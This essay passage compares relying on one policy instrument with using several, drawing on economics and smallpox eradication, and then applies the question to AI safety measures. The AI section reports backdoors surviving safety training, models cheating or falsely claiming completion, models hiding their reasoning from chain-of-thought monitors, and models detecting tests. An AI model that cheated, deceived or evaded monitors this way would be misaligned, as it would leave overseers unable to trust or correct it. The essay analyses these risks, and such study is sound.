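Planners are sometimes right to stake everything on one instrument, but whether they succeeded is a poor way to judge whether they were right. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s, asking how a government should set instruments such as taxes and interest rates to reach its targets. To reach one target, a government needs only one instrument if it knows exactly what each instrument does, but otherwise it should usually use several.

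### Tinbergen's rule

Economists normally took a government's policy as given and worked out its effect on employment or prices. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen instead took the desired results as given and solved for the policy. His rule is that a government generally needs as many independent instruments as it has targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of public spending adds 2 to employment and 1 to exports, while each unit of an export subsidy adds 1 to employment and 3 to exports. The government wants to raise employment by 10 and exports by 15. Three units of spending and four of subsidy will do it:

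employment: 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10

exports: 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 15

Five units of spending alone would also reach the employment target, but exports would rise by only 5.

The instruments in a plan have to do different things. In *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, Tobin (1990) argued that a government can't achieve both full employment and stable prices with its standard instruments, budgets and monetary policy, because both affect employment and prices in nearly the same way. Although different officials control them, they are close to being one instrument for this purpose.

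Under Tinbergen's rule, a war planner whose only target is the enemy's surrender needs one instrument, in sufficient quantity. Taken alone, the rule seems to favour relying on a single weapon, but this works only if the planner knows how much each unit of effort will achieve.

### Brainard's result

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the American economist William Brainard found that when a government is unsure how the economy will respond to its actions, "in general all instruments are used", even for a single target. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) credits the economist Fisher with deriving the general rule in 1962, and Brainard with making it popular.

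Say a planner puts effort a₁ into instrument 1 and a₂ into instrument 2, and wants a total effect of T. Each unit of effort has an uncertain effect, with mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of how widely the effect might vary). The planner's loss is the expected squared miss, so large misses count much more than small ones. If the two effects are independent, the loss has two parts, the square of the expected shortfall and the variance that the effort creates:

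loss = (T − a₁m₁ − a₂m₂)² + a₁²s₁² + a₂²s₂²

Call the expected shortfall G, so that G = T − a₁m₁ − a₂m₂. A little more effort on instrument 1 reduces the squared shortfall at a rate of 2m₁G and increases the variance at a rate of 2a₁s₁². The planner should stop when these rates are equal, which gives

a₁ = G × m₁/s₁²

and the same for instrument 2. Now let S be the sum of m²/s² over all the instruments. Putting the efforts back into the definition of G gives

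G = T − G × S, so G = T/(1 + S)

smallest loss = G² + G² × S = T²/(1 + S).

Every independent instrument with a nonzero mean effect adds to S and so reduces the loss. The table applies the formula to a few cases in which every instrument has a mean effect of 1.

| Instruments | S | Best effort | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 1.00T² |
| One with s = 0.5 | 4 | 0.80T | 0.20T² |
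| Two with s = 0.5, independent | 8 | 0.44T each | 0.11T² |
| One with s = 0.5 and one with s = 1, independent | 5 | 0.67T and 0.17T | 0.17T² |
| Two with s = 0.5, perfectly correlated | 4 | 0.80T in total | 0.20T² |

Adding a second instrument as good as the first nearly halves the loss. Even if the second is twice as uncertain, it should get a fifth of the effort. Tobin compared the policy-maker to a portfolio manager, who holds several investments for much the same reason.

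The gain disappears in the last row because two perfectly correlated instruments succeed and fail together, so splitting effort between them changes nothing. Partial correlation removes only part of the gain. With a correlation of 0.5, two equal instruments leave a loss of about 0.16T², and adding the second brings roughly half the benefit it would if the two were uncorrelated.

### More effort, or less?

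The table also shows that a planner with one uncertain instrument should aim for only 80 percent of the target. Pushing harder would close the expected gap, but the added variance would outweigh the gain. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, gets the same 80 percent for an interest rate whose mean effect is twice its standard deviation, and 50 percent when the two are equal. Williams, then the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, stressed that uncertainty did not justify doing nothing.

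A planner who ignores the uncertainty simply divides the target by the estimated effect. Montiel Olea and colleagues call this the "plug-in" rule, and show how badly it behaves when the estimate is small. Suppose T is 1 and s is still 0.5, and the estimated effect falls as disappointing reports come in:

| Estimated effect | Effort, ignoring uncertainty | Best effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
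| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

The Air Staff used something very like the plug-in rule in 1941, when its method led it to request more bombers whenever bombing accuracy fell. A modest disappointment can justify more effort, as the middle row shows. After a severe one, the planner should put in less, because the instrument might do almost nothing and each extra unit still adds risk. In the simplest case that Montiel Olea and colleagues examine, with one target and a true effect equal to the typical error in the estimate, following the plug-in rule is worse than doing nothing about 31 percent of the time.

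### A second instrument that adds nothing

Williams also found a case in which a planner should not use the second instrument until the first is exhausted. In normal times, the Federal Reserve influences the American economy by changing a short-term interest rate. It can also buy bonds, which Williams assumed would work through the same channel. The effects of bond purchases therefore carry all the uncertainty of a rate change, plus some of their own. In his model, the central bank should use only the interest rate until it reaches zero and can go no lower, and then buy bonds to provide part of the stimulus the economy still needs.

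This is consistent with Brainard's result because the uncertainty comes from a different source. Suppose the interest rate has a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If bond purchases multiply that effect by a second, independent uncertain number with the same mean and standard deviation, their own effect has a standard deviation of 0.75. That makes them less uncertain than the instrument with s = 1 in the first table, which received a fifth of the effort, but the best amount of bond buying is zero. The s = 1 instrument was useful because its errors were independent of the other instrument's. Bond purchases don't help in the same way, because they fail whenever the interest rate fails and sometimes when it works.

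An unused instrument can still be worth having. In a speech published as *Will Unconventional Policy Be the New Normal?*, Williams said that certain unconventional policies were best kept in reserve for another emergency. A planner can put all current effort into one instrument and still have a fallback, as long as someone maintains a second one.

### Where the benchmark stops applying

Brainard's argument for caution has a narrower scope than its fame suggests, according to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), because it holds without qualification only when the uncertain quantities are uncorrelated. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) finds that if uncertainty about how long a problem will last matters more than uncertainty about the instrument, the best policy may be more aggressive, presumably because a lingering problem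 does damage in every later period.

The choice is even harder with several targets, because an instrument may help with one and harm another. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that a planner who cares only about the worst case should then do nothing, though they don't recommend this. With a single instrument, the cautious rule does at most about 10 percent worse than inaction in the worst case, and often does far better.

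For military planners, the biggest problem is using the squared miss, which treats overshooting as badly as falling short. That makes sense for a central bank trying to keep prices steady, but a general doesn't mind winning by more than necessary. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, with any outcome above T a victory and any below it a defeat. The planner has a fixed amount of effort to divide between two independent instruments, each with a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

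| Expected outcome | Chance of victory, one instrument | Chance of victory, effort split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8T | 31% | 24% |
| 1.2T | 63% | 68% |

Splitting effort among several instruments makes the outcome more predictable, which helps the side that expects to win and hurts the side that expects to lose. A weaker side may therefore be right to gamble on one instrument. This is the best mathematical defence of Germany's "last card" in 1917, unrestricted submarine warfare, but it assumes that all defeats are equally bad. Germany risked a worse defeat because the gamble could end American neutrality.

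### Reasons to concentrate

The benchmark also assumes that a planner can use any instrument in any amount, at once and without set-up costs. These assumptions often fail in practice, and then one instrument may be best even for a planner who is not desperate.

Some instruments do nothing below a minimum scale. Suppose a planner has a budget of 100 and two programmes to choose from. Each needs at least 60 to have any effect, and then has a 70 percent chance of success. Spending 50 on each achieves nothing, while putting the money into one gives a 70 percent chance of success. If the budget rises to 120, the planner can afford both, and this argument for choosing one no longer applies. A planner who relies on it should be able to say where the threshold is and why the budget can't cover two.

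High fixed costs have a similar effect. In the first table, adding an equally good second instrument reduces the loss by about 0.09T², and a third would reduce it by only another 0.03T². If the training and equipment for a second instrument cost more than that reduction is worth, the planner should do without it. But the reduction grows with the square of T, so doubling the goal makes the second instrument worth four times as much. Fixed costs are therefore a much better reason to rely on one instrument in a village health project than in a world war.

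Lack of time can rule out an instrument that would otherwise be worth using. In March 1944, Eisenhower gave bombing railways priority over bombing oil, largely because the effects of bombing oil would come too late for the Normandy landings. But a short deadline can also be a reason to use more than one instrument. A planner with plenty of time can try one and switch if it fails, but a planner with only one chance should start both together if both are ready.

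Instruments may also get in each other's way. A government that tries to kill an enemy's leaders will find it harder to negotiate with them. In Brainard's model, suppose that using two equal instruments together weakens both, without making either less variable. Each has to lose about 29 percent of its average effect before the planner would do better with one alone:

2 × 0.71² ≈ 1.

Below that point, interference is worth accepting. A service that argues a joint task would disrupt its main work, as Harris did before Normandy, therefore also has to show that the disruption would be large.

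A small actor may be right to rely on one instrument even when the overall plan should not. Suppose governments have already put 0.8T of effort into instrument A, the best amount when A is the only instrument in use. More effort on A gains nothing, since the added variance cancels any reduction in the shortfall. A small initial effort on an unused instrument B, with a mean effect of 1, reduces the loss at a rate of 0.4T per unit, however uncertain B is. A charity with a little money should therefore put all of it into B. This argument assumes that governments keep paying for A and that other small charities don't all choose B.

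### The weakest link and the best shot

So far we have assumed that the effects of different instruments add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a common good can combine in other ways. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the outcome, much as a city wall protects only as well as its lowest section. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a cure, for example, patients need only the best cure found.

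Concentrating resources works very badly under a weakest-link rule, where the result depends on the worst part, because raising one section of a wall does nothing for the others. It works much better under a best-shot rule, where only the best result counts, but only if the planner knows which shot will be best. Suppose a fully funded laboratory will produce a cure whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, for an average of 50. Two independent laboratories, each with half the money and a range of 0 to c, give an average best result of two thirds of c. Splitting the money is therefore better on average if half the funding still buys more than three quarters of the full range (c above 75).

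Much of the wartime quarrel over bombers was about which rule applied. Harris treated the war as a best-shot contest, in which one powerful enough blow would make up for weakness elsewhere. Tizard's warning that Britain might lose the war in other ways fits the weakest-link rule, since bombing could not feed the country if the convoys failed.

The rule also affects how hard people work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would leave the work to others least under a weakest-link rule and most under a best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. If one service convinces everyone that it will deliver the decisive blow, the other services may have less reason to prepare, which would make the first service's claim to be indispensable partly true.

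### Did the vaccine alone end smallpox?

The eradication of smallpox, which WHO declared in 1980, is probably the best-known success of a campaign built around one instrument. The vaccine was excellent, and a large enough vaccination effort can push immunity past the threshold at which outbreaks die out. If each patient would infect five people in a population with no immunity, making four in five people immune reduces that to one, and slightly higher coverage ends the outbreak. WHO's experts at first asked countries to vaccinate at least 80 percent of their people.

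Better tools made this possible. Manufacturers freeze-dried the vaccine so that it could survive heat. *Smallpox Eradication*, an account of the African campaign, reports that teams in Guinea using jet injectors each averaged 2,000 vaccinations a day over two years. Health workers later adopted a two-pronged needle that used much less vaccine, and almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes.

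Mass vaccination eliminated smallpox in some countries but failed in others. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a comparison of the smallpox and malaria campaigns, gives the example of Central Java, which had 23 million people. A 1969 survey found that more than 95 percent had been vaccinated, which left up to 1.15 million unvaccinated. The region still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the teams had missed. The calculation of the herd immunity threshold assumes that immune and vulnerable people mix evenly, but the virus can keep spreading where vulnerable people live close together.

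WHO's experts responded to the disappointing result as the Air Staff had, by asking for more of the same. They called for 100 percent coverage, which critics scorned as impossible. Vaccinators went back to people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, and vaccinated them again. This raised the number of vaccinations without protecting the people who needed it.

William Foege, a missionary doctor in eastern Nigeria, showed that health workers could achieve more by finding each outbreak and vaccinating around it than by mass vaccination. Donald Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox campaign, adopted and promoted the idea. A tribute to him, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, calls the method "vastly better" than indiscriminate mass vaccination. Henderson also made "Target Zero" the campaign's slogan, which shifted attention from the number of vaccinations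 to the number of cases.

*Smallpox*, a medical review, describes how this "surveillance and containment" worked. Searchers followed up rumours and went from village to village looking for patients. They isolated each patient at or near home, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, then the neighbours and the residents of villages within 5 kilometres, using maps and a census of each house to check that they had missed nobody. They also warned health authorities in places where the patient might have caught the disease or carried it. At one point, 150,000 field workers were searching for cases in the Indian subcontinent.

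*Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* gives some idea of what the extra work adds by simulating an outbreak that starts with ten cases in a community of 10,000. Mass vaccination alone can end the outbreak, but it takes more doses than vaccinating around each case. When 2 percent of the population, or 200 people, are vaccinated each day, an average of 47.7 people die. Adding the capacity to trace and vaccinate five contacts a day reduces this to 33.7 deaths. Adding twenty a day reduces it to 20.1, which is 58 percent fewer deaths for a tenth more vaccinations a day. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ring vaccination, because tracing a contact takes more work than vaccinating the next person in a queue, and results from a simulated town may not hold in rural India.

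Ring vaccination had weaknesses too. Using another model, Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (*Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, 2004) found that it can contain an epidemic if doctors diagnose cases quickly, but even successful efforts vary greatly in size and length. Ring vaccination also benefited from the mass campaigns, which had presumably left fewer vulnerable people around each patient. The historical record therefore doesn't show that health workers could have skipped mass vaccination everywhere.

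WHO was right to stake the campaign on the vaccine, but would have been wrong to rely on mass vaccination alone. The threshold justified a large vaccination effort at first. Once teams had reached most people, each extra round achieved less, and searchers could tell them where the next dose would do most good. The two methods helped each other, so interference was not a reason to choose between them. Eradication was also a weakest-link task because one country with smallpox could reinfect the rest, so a method that worked in most countries was not enough. The malaria programme also had a powerful instrument, but it neglected the search for remaining cases.

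Both ways of vaccinating would have failed if the vaccine had stopped working. Containment would still have offered some protection, because parts of it did not depend on vaccine. For example, a guard at a patient's door could slow the disease in a village where the vaccine had spoiled. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace containment's roots partly to the English town of Leicester, which introduced prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine of smallpox cases in 1877.

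## Which AI safety measures are relied on alone?

In AI safety, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2026) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that people have often looked for "the" solution to alignment, meaning one extremely dependable technique. They call this the unitary model of AI safety and think that combining several protections has become the more common approach.

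People have placed especially high hopes in five measures: training on feedback, interpretability, chain-of-thought monitoring, having AI systems do the safety research, and slowing or stopping development. Few advocates have promised as much for these measures as Harris did for bombers. But a company may depend heavily on one measure while saying that it uses many, so its stated policy is not enough to tell whether it relies on one alone.

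### Training on feedback

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, which leaves it capable but erratic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and developers train a "reward model" to predict those judgements. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people consistently favour harmless answers, the language model becomes more likely to produce them. In a variant, another AI system judges the answers using a written list of principles.

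Dung and Mai describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a default step in building many language models. It needs few resources and makes models more helpful, so developers would probably use it even if it didn't make them safer. It works as a safety measure only if people can recognise a good answer and the reward model reflects what they want.

OpenAI, one of the main users of training on human feedback, said early on that this method would not be enough. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the method will not scale to such systems.

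Present systems also have problems. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Feedback training, examples of good answers and practice against hostile prompts could fail to remove it, even when combined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These are not everyday rates, because impossible tasks give a model an unusual reason to cheat.

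OpenAI still puts most weight on training. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra in September, calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model itself and monitoring "an additional layer". Alignment here begins with choosing the text the model first learns from and also includes feedback. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

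Halving the number of flags is a real improvement if flags are a good measure of misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour remains. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Some of the fall in flags may therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to see, although Astra also did better on other alignment tests.

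### Interpretability

Training can change a model's behavior without showing what causes it. Interpretability researchers look for the causes in the model's internal workings. The best-known case for their work is Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, hoped for a kind of brain scan for models that would find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

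The main difficulty in interpreting a language model is that most of its neurons respond to many unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers learned to pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts. They found over 30 million of these in one medium-sized Anthropic model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3 percent at most.

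Researchers can also follow some of a model's reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing "Dallas" triggers "Texas", which helps trigger "Austin". In a more practical test, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore help, though the test doesn't show that the teams needed them.

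Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before interpretability tools were ready. He found it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how such systems worked.

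Amodei came close to calling interpretability necessary, but he did not call it sufficient. He expected developers to use it along with training, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Even if interpretability revealed every problem in a model, developers would still need a way to fix them.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that no current line of research would produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path. The argument for that view is that a deceptive AI can easily tell its testers what they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

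Nanda thought this argument held interpretability to a lower standard than other tests. Interpretability tools make errors too, and researchers who find no sign of deception may simply have missed it. Even so, he wanted people to keep working on interpretability as one layer of defence, and wrote that it was "not the one thing that will save us". He and Amodei both wanted more interpretability work and expected to combine it with other measures, but they disagreed, mainly about how reliable it could become.

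In December, Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team had also moved from trying to understand models completely to developing methods it could test on existing models. One reason was an Anthropic study in which a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised as boring but effective "probes", simple tools that detect signs of a chosen concept in a model's internal activity. He said that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

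### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a prominent paper, cautiously endorsed the method. Its more than forty authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

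"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. The first is that a model may have to write its reasoning down on hard tasks. Most leading models use the Transformer design, which passes information through a fixed series of layers for each piece of text it produces. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to use that text, much as a person doing long division needs paper. The second is that models often write their reasoning down even on easier tasks, and some that were about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack".

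Monitoring a model's written reasoning offers weaker protection when the model writes out of habit than when the task requires it, because the model could lose the habit and still do the task. Even when the task requires written reasoning, the model may leave out the incriminating part, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues said monitoring was not a panacea and warned against a "false sense of safety".

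They also thought developers could easily spoil chain-of-thought monitoring. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring text that no longer reflects how it reaches decisions. New designs may also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise called monitoring a powerful tool that could be lost to technical and commercial pressures.

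The strongest claims for chain-of-thought monitoring concern what it already does. In *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Bowen Baker summarised OpenAI's experience by calling monitoring "highly effective" for catching misbehaviour, though he also called it fragile. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argued that monitoring might prove crucial, but that researchers had a lot of work to do before it could support a robust safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

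In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and it sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which people had told the model to hide something. This matters because a model that can hide its intentions may have nothing to hide. But monitoring is meant to help when developers are wrong about the model's intentions.

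Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used "looped" Transformers, which can run information through the same layers repeatedly, and that some safety experts worried more about what would come next. They feared other companies would copy and extend the method until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 warning.

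OpenAI's November study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concluded that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor. It found that better initial training and some design changes help models reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The study described these abilities as imperfect measures of how well monitoring works. The same month, OpenAI reported that a newer version of Astra was better at avoiding monitoring in some tests, which the blogger thezvi noted with alarm in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

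### AI systems as safety researchers

OpenAI's Superalignment plan of July 2023 was perhaps the closest a major AI company has come to relying on one idea to solve alignment. The company proposed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years.

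Even this plan had several parts. The company planned to develop ways for AI to help people judge difficult work, to search models automatically for faults, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. It also said other teams would keep working on the safety of existing products.

The plan soon ran short of support inside the company. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later, after both its leaders had left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI's supposed main bet seems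 to have lost out to other work, whereas bomber enthusiasts were accused of taking resources from everything else.

The idea itself has since produced some impressive results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from April, describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

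(result − weak teacher's performance) ÷ (strong model's best possible performance − weak teacher's performance).

For example, if the teacher got 60 percent of questions right and the strong model could get 80 percent, a result of 75 percent would score 0.75. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

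Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems they had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. Anthropic tried the method on a full-sized commercial model and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating "this kind of research" was already practical. Anthropic wrote that the result was "certainly not" a sign that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists, because the researchers had picked a problem with an unusually clear score.

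#### The study of ten faults

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) tried the approach on ten faults, including deception, made-up claims and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again. The copies shared their results but could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

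The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, so a model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. For two tests with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4,

while the ordinary average is 0.5. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

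For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the AI research agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the agents had not just found ways to pass particular tests.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct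 comparison.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated check of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet had been working to raise this score, so it may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere.

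Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most were repeat runs in the hope of a better score by chance, and none became a reported result. However, a monitor can count only the cheating it detects, and the researchers warn that an AI that tried harder to cheat might manipulate the tests.

A version of the study on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because some faults have no test yet and the researchers did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training.

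Bowkis and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, think these limits are serious. Someone eventually has to judge whether all the test results add up to a safe system, and people are bad at such judgements. AI systems doing research, if trained to win human approval, would tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Most sciences correct such mistakes when a later experiment fails, but here the first clear sign could be a dangerous system already in use. The experiments don't address this objection, because they used problems that already had a good test, while the 2023 plan depended on solving problems without one.

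### Slowing down or stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stark case for halting advanced AI development in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A complete halt would be sufficient against future systems for as long as it lasted, because nobody has to make a dangerous system safe if nobody builds it. It would do nothing about existing systems. It is also a weakest-link measure, because one developer who carries on can defeat it.

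Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever developers give up to make a system safe, including performance. They write that building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would prevent a catastrophe, but that this is not a viable proposal because so many people would gain by building something better.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote of AI progress that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time. But if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. He proposed delay as a way to make another measure work, and limits on chip exports to China to secure the lead.

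OpenAI has since slowed some of its own work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes pausing training inside the company and holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. These documents call for time and other protections, so they don't treat delay as sufficient.

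A pause by one company is also much weaker than a general halt. It can stop that company from releasing a dangerous model too early, but competitors can continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, made the same point about hard-to-monitor designs. According to Fortune, he told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and urged him to help create an industry standard.

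### What developers say and what they depend on

The main developers say they do not rely on any one of these measures. OpenAI describes its policy as defence in depth, with several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. Dung and Mai found that Google DeepMind describes a similar approach to protecting against misuse. After incidents in 2026 in which tests had depended too heavily on isolating the models, OpenAI wrote that it should not rely on isolation alone.

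Actual dependence is harder to judge from outside. The last column below is a rough assessment based on what companies have published.

| Measure | What advocates expect to combine it with | Present dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Monitoring and limits on what the model can reach | Heavy, especially once a model is in public use |
| Interpretability | Training to correct the faults it finds | Limited, since the largest claims are about future tools |
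| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Other ways of overseeing models | Substantial at OpenAI |
| AI safety researchers | People who choose the tests and check the results | Limited, mostly experiments |
| Slowing development | Safety work done in the time gained | Occasional, at individual companies |

None of the five measures is a clear case of over-reliance under the four tests, because developers fund several measures and have some fallbacks. The weakest point is the quality of those fallbacks. OpenAI relies mainly on alignment for models in public use, and monitoring is one of the main protections if alignment fails. In November, OpenAI called the ability to monitor its models "a core pillar" of its safety cases, but predicted that their written reasoning, or chain of thought, would become harder to monitor. Monitors can also watch a model's actions, and OpenAI said in September that it needed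 methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It will have a good fallback only if those methods improve before chain-of-thought monitoring gets much worse.

### How far does the military comparison hold?

AI companies want to release their models, which gives them a reason to believe that their safeguards work. The interwar air forces had a similar incentive, since the RAF, for example, wanted to remain independent. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and he also urged competitors to invest in interpretability.

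AI companies also produce many of the figures people use to judge them. OpenAI ran the simulation in which its new model received fewer flags, and Anthropic's models served as both researchers and cheating monitors in the August study. Bomber Command also reported on its own raids until Cherwell had a civil servant examine the photographs. Even accurate figures may be weak evidence, since a model that scores well on an honesty test could still be dishonest when the stakes are high.

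The comparison is weaker for the advocates' behavior. Harris dismissed rival targets as panaceas and kept promising victory, whereas Nanda publicly gave up a belief on which much of his field had been built, and the paper supporting chain-of-thought monitoring has the word "fragile" in its title. AI safety also has less of the rivalry found between military services, because one company usually controls the training, the monitoring and the decision to release. The strongest rivalry is between companies, and it hinders slowing down more than it hinders using several safeguards at once.

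A more important difference is that a safety measure can change the system it is meant to control. The Germans dispersed their ball bearing factories because they understood that they were being bombed, but an AI model may adapt without understanding anything. If developers keep only the versions whose reasoning looks innocent, they may be selecting for models that hide their reasoning well. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar "evolutionary pressure" when developers use monitoring to find and fix faults over many rounds of training. This resembles the mosquitoes' resistance to DDT more than anything in the bombing campaigns. More advanced models might also learn that they are being monitored and hide their reasoning deliberately.

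AI developers have one large advantage over the airmen of the 1930s: they can test many of their measures before they badly need them. Anthropic's teams could search for a fault that a colleague had planted. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could ask it to evade its monitors. The RAF had no comparable way to find out how Germans would respond to years of bombing.

These trials are most useful for finding faults that people already know about, and some models can detect when someone is testing them. Nobody can safely release a powerful, misaligned system to test whether the safeguards hold. The Americans could stop after the Schweinfurt raids, find escort fighters and try again, but if Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI developers may not get a second attempt after the most serious failure.

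## Do several AI safeguards together solve the problem?

The main AI developers say they combine several safeguards. This works well when the safeguards fail on different occasions. If they tend to fail together, a plan with five safeguards will look much safer than a plan with one but may be hardly any safer.

### Defence in depth

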